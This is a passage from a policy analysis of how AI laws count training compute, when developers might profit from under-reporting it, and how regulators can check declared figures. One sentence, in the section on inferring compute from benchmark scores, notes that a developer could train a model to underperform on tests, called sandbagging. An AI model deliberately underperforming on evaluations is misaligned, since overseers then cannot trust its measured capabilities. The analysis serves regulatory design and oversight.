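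Casper and colleagues accept that the distinction is difficult to draw, and they would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. Even so, the exemption seems to offer little benefit for the effort. Refusal training accounts for only part of the roughly 1% of compute that fine-tuning has usually added to the main run, and exempting so little is unlikely to determine whether a developer does safety work.

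Casper and colleagues' other main demand is an itemised report, similar to a company's financial accounts, listing the developer's activities, estimates and exemptions. A developer that used another company's closed model could estimate the compute from the market price. Regulators would revise the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. An itemised report would be useful even under a narrow definition. The developer in the example would list the parent model and the failed experiments along with its total of 1.07 × 10^25, so a regulator that later changed the definition could calculate the new total from the same report.

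### The narrower proposals

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief takes nearly the opposite position. According to Casper and colleagues, it recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out recomputation and discarded branches, and letting the calculation depend on context, all of which they regard as loopholes. Both sides have a stake in these rules. The Forum represents large AI developers, which would have to carry out the extra duties. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds Casper and Bailey.

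Erben and colleagues built on the Forum's brief. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second condition matters for models that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of this computation. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the program at that stage of its learning.

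By the same reasoning, they would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital names synthetic data. They point out that human-written data adds nothing to the total and that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a given text. If the invented model's synthetic data is reusable, their method gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission followed the recital, and under its approach the model is above the threshold.

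Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on combined models. If a developer joined ten existing models into one mixture-of-experts model, their proposal would count only the compute of the largest, because the combination would not be ten times as capable. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP under this proposal and, on a natural reading of the Commission's list, as 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence of it.

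They would also let providers skip detailed records of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, reasoning that thresholds work in orders of magnitude. That seems too generous near a threshold. In the example, post-training is 16% of the 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and leaving it out would make the model appear to be well below the threshold.

### Whether a parent model should count

The largest disagreement is over parent models, which account for 30 of the 44.9 units in the example. Casper and colleagues would count the parent's training in full, unless the parent was an open model from another developer. The Commission leaves out the parent's training, as do Erben and colleagues.

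Erben and colleagues consider it impractical to attribute a parent model's compute to its students. Even with complete information about both models, nobody could work out how much of the parent's training had improved the student. A developer may also have used many parents. One public dataset for teaching models human preferences drew on 17 different models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. It is also unclear how to count a parent's compute when it has ten students. If developers count the parent's full 3 × 10^25 FLOP toward each student, all ten will cross the European threshold, however small they are.

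Distillation can make a student model far more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because the student learns from a parent model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold at the frontier, but large developers use distillation too. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

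If a threshold is meant to pick out the most capable models, leaving the parent's compute out of the student's total is defensible while the parent is on the market, because the parent then has to meet the requirements itself and its students are usually weaker. This is much harder to defend when the parent stays inside the company. The developer then declares only the student's compute, and it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers the parent, because it is unclear how the Act applies to internal models. Regulators could avoid the attribution problem by having developers name the parent and report its compute separately.

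### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at under $6 million. This is a well-known example of narrow scope, though it concerns money rather than FLOP. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

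Casper and colleagues call this accounting myopic, particularly because it leaves out R1, a reasoning model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's abilities. They conclude that the real cost was much higher. They may be right, but R1 is probably not the main reason. DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's own pre-trained base, so adding R1's full cost would count the same pre-training twice. Only R1's further training would be new. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. At that rate, R1 would add roughly $1 million. The research and experiments may have cost far more, but the report gave no figure for them.

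DeepSeek did not misreport, since it stated what it had left out. The choice of scope also did not decide V3's position under the AI Act, because the run took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP and a fifth more computation would still leave it far below the 10^25 threshold. However, a requirement that developers count everything would need a rule against counting the same computation twice when two models share a base.

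### Computation that the lists miss

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how the rules treated the rest. Epoch AI and its co-authors, some of whom work for a company that the Act regulates, argue that this is changing. In 2025, they estimated that compute for reasoning training, which teaches models to solve problems step by step, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. They expected that reasoning training could soon account for most training compute.

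Some work is hard to classify as counted or excluded. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. Other developers use models to judge the quality of data, filter it or add reasoning steps to simple maths problems. This work should probably count under the Commission's general rule, because it contributes to the new model's capabilities, but none of the Commission's examples makes this certain. Erben and colleagues would exclude all data preparation.

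The 0.2 units in the example may also understate the importance of reward models. A developer may have to generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission's list leaves out the compute used to train such models, whatever their size.

Even a complete count would treat all operations alike, though Epoch AI argues that their effects differ greatly. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that o1-high was GPT-4o with added reasoning training that used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. But part of the gain came from letting the model think longer before answering, so the comparison does not show how much the training alone achieved.

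Time spent thinking uses inference compute (computation used to run a model), which the thresholds leave out after release. Ansari cites earlier research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identified three other ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models or expand an existing model. Better counting rules could address these three methods, but not inference compute, because each of the three relies on training that somebody has already done.

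Erben and colleagues accept this limit because they consider inference after release a matter for the companies that use a model, outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers. Their view fits a threshold that applies before a model is on the market, when nobody knows how intensively customers will run it. But developers increasingly sell the model together with the tools built around it. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic equips Claude with tools and databases that make it a much better programmer without further training.

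The line between training and use can also be hard to draw. A model that writes 100 answers and keeps the best performs the same operations whether that answer goes to a customer or into the next round of training, but those operations count toward the European total only in the second case. A developer may also later train on answers it first produced for paying customers. The Commission's wording on private synthetic data seems to cover these answers, but the developer could object that it would have done that computation anyway. For a popular chatbot, the disputed computation could be larger than the training run.

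## When under-reporting would pay

A developer whose model comes out slightly above a threshold can avoid the extra duties by declaring less, but it risks a penalty if someone finds out. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed offences as choices in which people weigh the gain against the punishment they can expect. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income Tax Evasion*, applied this reasoning to taxpayers who declare their own income. For a developer that cares only about the average outcome (economists call it risk-neutral), misreporting pays when

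S > p × F

The saving from escaping the duties, divided by the penalty, gives the chance of detection and punishment at which misreporting stops paying. If a developer would save €3 million and the penalty is €15 million, that chance is 20%. It falls to about 17% if a developer that gets caught must also carry out the duties it avoided, because it then keeps the saving only if it isn't caught. A lower chance or a smaller penalty would be enough to deter a developer that dislikes risk.

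### What each law punishes

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the Act, cites maximum fines of €35 million or 7%, but those apply to uses of AI that the Act prohibits.

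| Law | What it punishes | Fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the Act, such as a missing notification; false or incomplete answers to a formal request | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents and incident reports; breaking one's own safety framework; materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | None stated, but statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
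| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same, plus false information in the registration | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a missing annual audit | As in California | As in New York |

In Europe, a developer is not liable for an honest mistake it made despite taking care. The Commission's 30% margin helps such a developer show that it took care.

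None of the three American laws requires a developer to declare a compute figure, so none directly punishes a false one. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and a false count of operations is at most indirectly such a statement. A developer that miscounts is more likely to break the law by failing to publish the required documents. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so as the act is worded, failing to publish because of an honest miscount would still be a violation, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

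New York's law could become stricter. Under the bill reproduced in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the new oversight office may consider additional reporting requirements, which could include compute figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency lacks such broad power to make rules. The law firm also considers both laws likely targets for a federal challenge. A developer that expects a court to strike down the law will give less weight to the penalty.

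Illinois's legislature has passed SB 315, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as the state's new safety law. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A company that wrongly places itself below the threshold will not hire one. The audit is more useful against a company that admits to one frontier model and conceals another, because the auditor is allowed to see all the materials it reasonably needs.

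California's legislators lowered the maximum penalty in SB 53 while drafting it; it had been $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amending act then cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The governor signed the amending act in March 2026, nine months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

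### What a developer would save

Published estimates of the saving from under-reporting are poor. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit that works on AI policy, put the cost of complying at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months on each model, and a second external evaluation after the model failed the first. These assumptions were meant to overestimate the cost, but the estimate is for the European Parliament's draft of the Act. The final duties for models with systemic risk differ and include cybersecurity, which could cost far more than paperwork.

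*Red Teaming AI Policy* relays cost estimates of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, but these are for AI systems in general. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable".

At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, The Future Society's five employees would cost about $500,000. Delay could cost much more. Suppose a company with annual revenue of €500 million expects a new model to bring in half of it. If evaluations hold up the release by two weeks, the company postpones almost €10 million in revenue, and loses some of it for good if customers go elsewhere. The table therefore tries three savings, each in the currency of the law concerned, and shows the chance of detection below which misreporting would pay:

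| Saving | California, one violation ($1 million) | EU, turnover up to €500 million (€15 million) | EU, turnover of €10 billion (€300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 million | Pays even if detection is certain | 33% | 1.7% |
| 50 million | Pays even if detection is certain | Pays even if detection is certain | 17% |

These are the maximum fines, and a regulator that imposed half the maximum would need twice the chance of detection. Neither law has been in force long enough to show how often regulators detect a false figure.

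California's law is a somewhat stronger deterrent than its column suggests, because the penalty applies to each violation. A large developer that ignored the law for a year might fail to publish its framework and one transparency report, and fail to send four quarterly summaries of its assessments of internal use. If a court counted six violations, the maximum would be $6 million. In New York, the same six violations could cost up to $16 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others.

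The saving also depends on what the developer already does. A developer has most to gain from concealing its first frontier model. Under SB 53, a company with one frontier model already needs a safety framework, so concealing a second saves only the work specific to that model. SB 53 also notes that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily.

Companies with revenue of $500 million or less fall outside SB 53's penalty clause, but they would also gain very little from reporting a false compute figure. Their transparency report consists of basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and their other duty is to report serious incidents.

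In Europe, smaller companies face the heavier duties too. A fine of €15 million is three quarters of annual turnover for a company that takes in €20 million, so it should deter that company more than a 3% fine deters a large one. But a company can't pay more than it has, so if its assets are worth €4 million, the calculation should use €4 million for F.

### Why the risk lies close to the threshold

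In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer saves more by hiding more income. A developer that under-reports its training compute, by contrast, gains the same whether it takes off 5% or 95%, as long as the reported figure is below the threshold. It therefore has no reason to take off more than it needs to, and a developer whose actual compute is below the threshold has no reason to under-report at all.

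The chance of detection probably rises with the size of the lie. A developer that used 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation can report a total below the European threshold by claiming 36%, which no outsider would find strange. A developer that used 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation would have to claim less than 4%, or hide most of its chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detection is 5% for a model at 1.2 times the threshold, 20% at twice the threshold and 90% at ten times. The developer has a turnover of €1 billion, so the maximum fine is €30 million, and under-reporting would save it €5 million. If detection always led to the maximum fine, the expected fines would be €1.5 million, €6 million and €27 million, so under-reporting would pay only in the first case. If it saved €10 million, it would also pay in the second case, but not in the third.

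Developers close to the line also have honest alternatives to under-reporting. The developer with 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP could have ended its run about 9% early, losing little capability and saving roughly $700,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume. It might also have found an honest way to count its compute that gave a lower total. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that high compliance costs and heavy penalties will push companies towards "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion in which they follow the letter of the law but evade its purpose.

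Lying is therefore most tempting for two kinds of developer. The first discovers after training, when it is too late to shorten the run, that its model has crossed the threshold, perhaps because it forgot to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The second wants a model trained with two or three times the threshold's compute. That is too far above the threshold to cut back without making the model much worse, but close enough for a false figure to look plausible.

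More developers will reach this position. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The first companies to cross a threshold tend to be large and closely watched. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies that attract less attention will also come near it.

### What lowers the payoff

Reporting a low figure is worth less to a developer if the European Commission may designate its model anyway. If the developer expects a 40% chance of designation, a saving of €5 million is worth €3 million to it.

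The developer of a harmless model can contest the presumption of systemic risk instead of under-reporting its training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer that succeeds may stop further evaluations and drop the extra security measures. The developer of a dangerous model doesn't get this relief, so the models that developers still misreport are likely to be more dangerous than average for their size.

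Employees may expose under-reporting. Several people usually know how many chips a training run used, including the engineers who ran them and the accountants who paid for them. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing a false figure, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Their decisions are not actually independent, though, since loyalty or fear may keep the whole workforce silent.

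SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the chips may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. Its protections also bind only frontier developers, so an employee who challenged a dismissal might first have to prove the disputed compute figure. Illinois copied most of these protections, while New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

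Competitors may have reason to report a rival that under-reports. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and those developers share the cost of the oversight office, so each one that stays off the list increases what the others pay. But competitors will rarely know a rival's compute precisely, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* treats verifying undeclared training runs as a challenge alongside verifying declared ones.

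Reputation probably matters more than the fine in California. If under-reporting saves $5 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the total loss on detection has to reach $25 million before under-reporting stops being profitable. A fine of $1 million leaves $24 million to come from lost customers, wary investors and closer supervision of the company's other models. That is 0.24% of the value of a $10 billion company, and a large developer could easily lose that much in a scandal. But customers might not treat a disputed count of operations as a scandal, particularly if the developer could present it as a disagreement over method.

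### Reasons to overstate compute

Some developers would prefer to over-report their compute. A large training run suggests a capable model, which can impress customers, investors and potential recruits. A government that gives money or chips to national champions may also want evidence that they work at the frontier. A cautious developer near the threshold may notify early because it would rather file an unnecessary notification than risk a fine.

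The European rule on modified models creates another motive to misreport, in this case by overstating compute. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, so a higher original figure lets it use more compute without becoming one. For a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 6.7 × 10^24. If the original developer claimed 4 × 10^25, the limit would double. The gain would go mainly to the companies modifying the model, so the original developer would benefit only if the higher limit attracted users. The original developer would have the heavier duties at either figure, because both are above the threshold.

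These motives do not reliably cancel the motive to under-report, because a company can give different figures to different audiences. It might advertise a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to investors and send the Commission no notification. The contradiction would at least give the Commission reason to ask questions, and a false answer to a formal request is punishable whether it is too high or too low. Commercial pressure can also favour a low figure, as with DeepSeek's $6 million, which drew attention because it seemed so small.

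### When lying has a cost

The deterrence model predicts what a developer will do under a given law. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied how to write an agreement when only one party sees the true result and can disguise it at a cost. Suppose a farmer insures a harvest, and hiding a sack of grain costs $3 in storage and trouble. If the insurer pays $5 for each missing sack, the farmer gains by hiding some. If it pays $2, the farmer has no reason to hide any, but bears more of any real loss. An agreement can thus prevent falsification by making payment depend only weakly on the report, though in some settings the best agreement allows some falsification.

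With a compute threshold, all the extra duties begin at one point, so a small reduction that takes the reported figure below the threshold saves a developer their full cost. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the duties cost €5 million, and each 10^24 FLOP hidden costs €1 million in forged records and other precautions. Every developer that used between 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP then gains by under-reporting. If the duties instead rose steadily from zero at 10^25 FLOP to €5 million at 2 × 10^25, hiding 10^24 FLOP would save at most €0.5 million and still cost €1 million, so no developer would gain by it.

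Some duties would not divide in this way, since half a cybersecurity programme may protect nothing. The theory also fits European practice badly in one respect. A developer that claims to be below 10^25 sends no notification, and staying silent is about as easy for a large run as for a small one. Larger lies become harder to sustain than smaller ones only when somebody asks for the records. The basic model also leaves out audits and fines, which a regulator can use alongside a more gradual increase in duties.

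### Giving the figure less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied a decision-maker who relies on data that people can manipulate, when some people are better at it than others. They found that the decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than the data seem to deserve. People then manipulate less, which makes the data more informative.

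A lender's use of credit scores illustrates the result. In a simple version of the model, applicants' true creditworthiness has a variance of 1 and their skill at inflating scores has a variance of 4. Each applicant inflates their score by that skill times the weight the lender gives the score. The lender corrects for average inflation but cannot tell who inflated more. At a weight of 1, its average squared error is 4, compared with 1 if it ignored scores. If it keeps adjusting the weight to the scores it receives, it settles at 0.5, with an error of 0.5. If it commits to a weight of 0.42, the error falls to about 0.46. Scores are then more reliable, so the lender will be tempted to raise the weight, and the benefit disappears if applicants expect it to do so.

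For compute, this suggests that regulators should give less weight to the declared figure and more to other evidence. Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion because compute is only weakly linked to risk, which would be a problem even if every developer reported honestly. The EU's power to designate models is a step in this direction, whereas California gives the figure full weight. A statute is at least a good way to commit to a rule, since a regulator cannot change it whenever the figures look reliable.

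But Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker can adjust a decision by degrees, while a threshold law has to place each model above or below a line. The lender also faces many applicants it knows little about. A regulator deals with a few dozen developers at most and can investigate them one by one. Giving compute less weight helps only if the other evidence is harder to manipulate.

### Work that nobody measures

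Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A teacher with 30 hours a week, for example, might not mind how she divides them between preparing pupils for a test and teaching them to reason. Even a small bonus for test scores would then give her a reason to spend all 30 hours on test preparation. If reasoning matters enough, the school does better to pay a fixed salary.

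A compute threshold penalises the measured activity instead of rewarding it, so the same logic predicts that developers will shift away from counted computation. A developer could put more effort into a parent model, or have the finished model do more computation before it answers, and still declare a true figure. Holmström and Milgrom's theory therefore predicts real changes in behaviour better than it predicts misreporting.

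Of the assumptions, the teacher's indifference fits developers least. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prefer one use of computation over another, and the duties may cost little compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for renting 10^26 operations. A threshold also raises the cost of an extra operation only when that operation crosses it. The duties should therefore change the choice mainly for developers who are near the threshold and have almost equally good alternatives. Other developers are moving computation into reasoning and inference because it improves their models, so a general shift in that direction is weak evidence of avoiding the law.

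## How a regulator can check a declared figure

A developer can declare too low a compute figure for a model the regulator knows about, or it can keep a training run secret. In the second case, the regulator has no figure to test and must first find the run. Erben and colleagues describe checks for both problems, and most of these checks use records that companies already keep.

In Europe, a regulator should usually have a figure to check even for a model below 10^25 FLOP, because providers of general-purpose models generally have to document their compute, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. A Californian official who suspected a company of exceeding the threshold would have no declared figure to start from.

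### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The check that takes the fewest resources is to have the developer calculate its training compute twice, once from the chips and once from the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the Commission can already demand the inputs. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 between the results as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller differences, the regulator could ask the developer to justify each input.

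Honest calculations can differ by up to a factor of 2, which leaves a lot of room below 10. Suppose a developer declares 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP using a false number of training tokens, but its chip records are accurate:

| Estimate from the chips | Ratio to the declared figure | How a regulator might read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 | Within the Commission's 30% margin |
| 1.9 × 10^25 | 2 | No wider than the gap between honest methods can be |
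| 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 | Unusual, but short of what the study treats as implausible |
| 10^26 | 10.5 | Implausible |

In all four cases, the model exceeds the European threshold and the developer has not notified the Commission. The check is weakest in the first two cases, where the developer also has the most reason to lie.

A factor of 10 is also a poor dividing line because the gap to expect between estimates depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest estimate was only about 24% above the lowest, so a fivefold gap for a similar model would be very suspicious. For the small model in the Commission's annex that appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, the two methods differ by a factor of 12, probably without dishonesty. It would make more sense for a regulator to ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds the 30% margin, and to draw conclusions only from the answer.

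No ratio can expose a developer that falsifies its inputs consistently. Both formulas are public, so anyone can work out which inputs produce a given total. If a run took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the documents show half the true training time and half the true number of tokens, both methods give 9.5 × 10^24. The comparison only tests whether the documents agree with each other, and the same company wrote them all. Asking for more documents makes falsification more work and involves more employees, but a consistently false account will still pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison cannot detect fraud. To detect it, the regulator needs at least one figure that it can observe itself or get from someone other than the developer.

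A forecast made before training would be somewhat harder to falsify, because the developer may not yet know that it will want a lower figure. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission once they have committed the resources for the main run, up to two weeks before it starts. The notification would state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration. The Commission could later compare this plan with the final figure. The plan would be most useful for runs that developers expect to finish just below the threshold, but the AI Act doesn't require notice of those.

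### Energy use

A regulator can also estimate how long the chips ran from electricity consumption. It divides energy use by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then puts the result into the hardware formula.

A training run on 16,000 H100s for 20 days takes 7.68 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run uses about 10 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that declared half the chip-hours would have to explain the other 5 million kilowatt-hours. But if the regulator knew only that each chip drew between 1.1 and 1.5 kilowatts, its estimate from electricity use would range from 6.7 to 9.1 million chip-hours. It would also have to rely on the developer's figure for utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still uses electricity.

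Energy records might expose a developer that left out half its training compute, but not one that left out a tenth. The records also have to cover the training run separately, because a company's annual total includes all its other energy use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often using it would produce false alarms.

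An electricity company's bill would be better evidence of energy use than the developer's own estimate. The AI Act accepts an estimate, and a developer can calculate one from the chip-hours it has declared. That estimate will agree with the declaration whether or not the declaration is true.

### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose billing records show the type and number of chips, the hours and the network connections. Cloud companies could therefore provide third-party reports, meaning figures that reach the regulator from someone other than the developer. Ansari rates such records as usable today.

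Billing records set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run. If the bill shows 7.68 million H100-hours, the customer cannot have performed more than 2.73 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit peak speed. A declaration of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would imply that the chips averaged 15% of their peak, which would call for an explanation, while 9.5 × 10^24 would imply a normal 35%. Cloud companies can also narrow the estimate by measuring activity inside the cluster, though they don't need these measurements for billing.

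A customer may also have used some of the hours for other work. Software can help identify training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has tested them systematically against customers who disguise their work. The European rules also require a regulator to distinguish between training runs, because the Commission leaves failed experiments out of the total. A developer could therefore attribute surplus hours to failed experiments, and the regulator might not be able to disprove this from the cloud company's records.

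Compute providers' records are less useful as a check when a developer divides work among several providers, or when the developer and provider belong to the same group or work closely together. If a developer trains in its own data centre, the regulator has no outside provider to ask. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would often need the help of another government.

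Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary system in which the developer asks its cloud company for the data and submits it as proof. This would give honest developers near the threshold an easy way to support their figures. If most of them used it, the Commission could concentrate on the rest.

### Working backwards from performance

Training compute predicts a model's loss, which helps to predict its benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator reverse this calculation by testing the model and estimating how much pre-training compute such scores normally require. The regulator would need no trade secrets, and it could test a model already on the market without the developer's help.

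If a model declared at 3 × 10^24 FLOP performed as well as recent models that took 3 × 10^25, the regulator would have reason to ask why. The method is too imprecise for smaller gaps. Suppose loss falls by 3% each time compute doubles, close to the rate that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models in 2020. A 3% error in the regulator's estimate of the loss would then put its estimate of the compute off by a factor of 2.

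Even a tenfold gap can have an innocent explanation. The developer may have better algorithms or data, or it may have distilled the model from a larger one, whose training compute the Commission does not count. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every nine months, a model that matches a rival from 18 months earlier needs only a quarter of the rival's compute. A model that reasons at length will also score higher than its pre-training compute suggests. Conversely, a developer that underreports compute can hide the gap by training the model to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

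Erben and colleagues propose the method for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold, and it seems suited to that. A suspicious score would justify requesting records but would not prove the declared figure false. The European Commission may not need that proof, since it can designate a model based on its capabilities.

### Finding undeclared runs

A regulator looking for undeclared runs can start with the companies that have enough chips to carry one out. Cloud companies could identify their large customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so if that were the threshold,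 a warning at half of it would come at about 3.5 million. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers that trained highly capable models.

A regulator could map large clusters of company-owned chips using public announcements, compulsory reports from owners, and sales records from chip makers. Satellite or infrared images might reveal unreported data centres. Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and would reserve it for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

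The minimum size for including a cluster on the map has to match the training compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 set its minimum at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40% utilisation, reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A European map that used the American minimum would therefore miss many clusters that could train a model above the European threshold.

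A map shows what a company could do, which is of little use to a regulator checking the largest companies. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which together would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours at 40% utilisation. A map is more useful for identifying a company that nobody had thought capable of a large run, though the regulator would then have to ask what the company had trained.

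Once a company releases a model, the regulator at least knows that the model exists and can test it. An internal model has no public release to reveal it, so the regulator would depend on cluster data or on someone who knew about the training run.

### Information from employees

An employee can provide evidence that other checks miss. If a developer's engineers calculated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a manager changed the figure to 9.5 × 10^24, comparing methods would not expose the change, because the difference is within the 30% margin. An employee could expose it by providing the original spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would also show whether the developer had reason to believe the lower figure, which matters because the AI Act punishes only intentional or negligent violations.

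Whistleblowers can report undeclared runs too, and Erben and colleagues propose extending protection to employees of cloud companies. But the regulator cannot decide when to use this check, because it depends on somebody knowing the true figure, recognising that it matters legally and accepting the risk of speaking. An engineer may know how many chips ran without knowing what the company declared.

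People who work with providers can report possible breaches securely and confidentially through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act also extends the protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Interviews could help expose false documents that are consistent with one another, since engineers, accountants and managers would all have to give the same false account.

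### The Commission's powers in practice

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can request the provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, these requests go to the model's provider, and the article does not mention cloud companies. The Commission could presumably still ask the provider for its cloud invoices. The provider could alter them, but that would be risky because the cloud company has the originals.

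A further regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out how the Commission can examine a model. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the same access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, after considering their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

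With access to the weights, the Commission could count the parameters itself and so verify one of the two inputs to the architecture method. The weights do not record the other input, the number of training tokens. The regulation does not list training logs among the things a provider must give access to, and the hosting infrastructure it does list is where a model runs after training. The Commission would have to request the logs as information, and so would again rely on what the developer sent.

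Its first formal requests were about other matters. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 on copyright and training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

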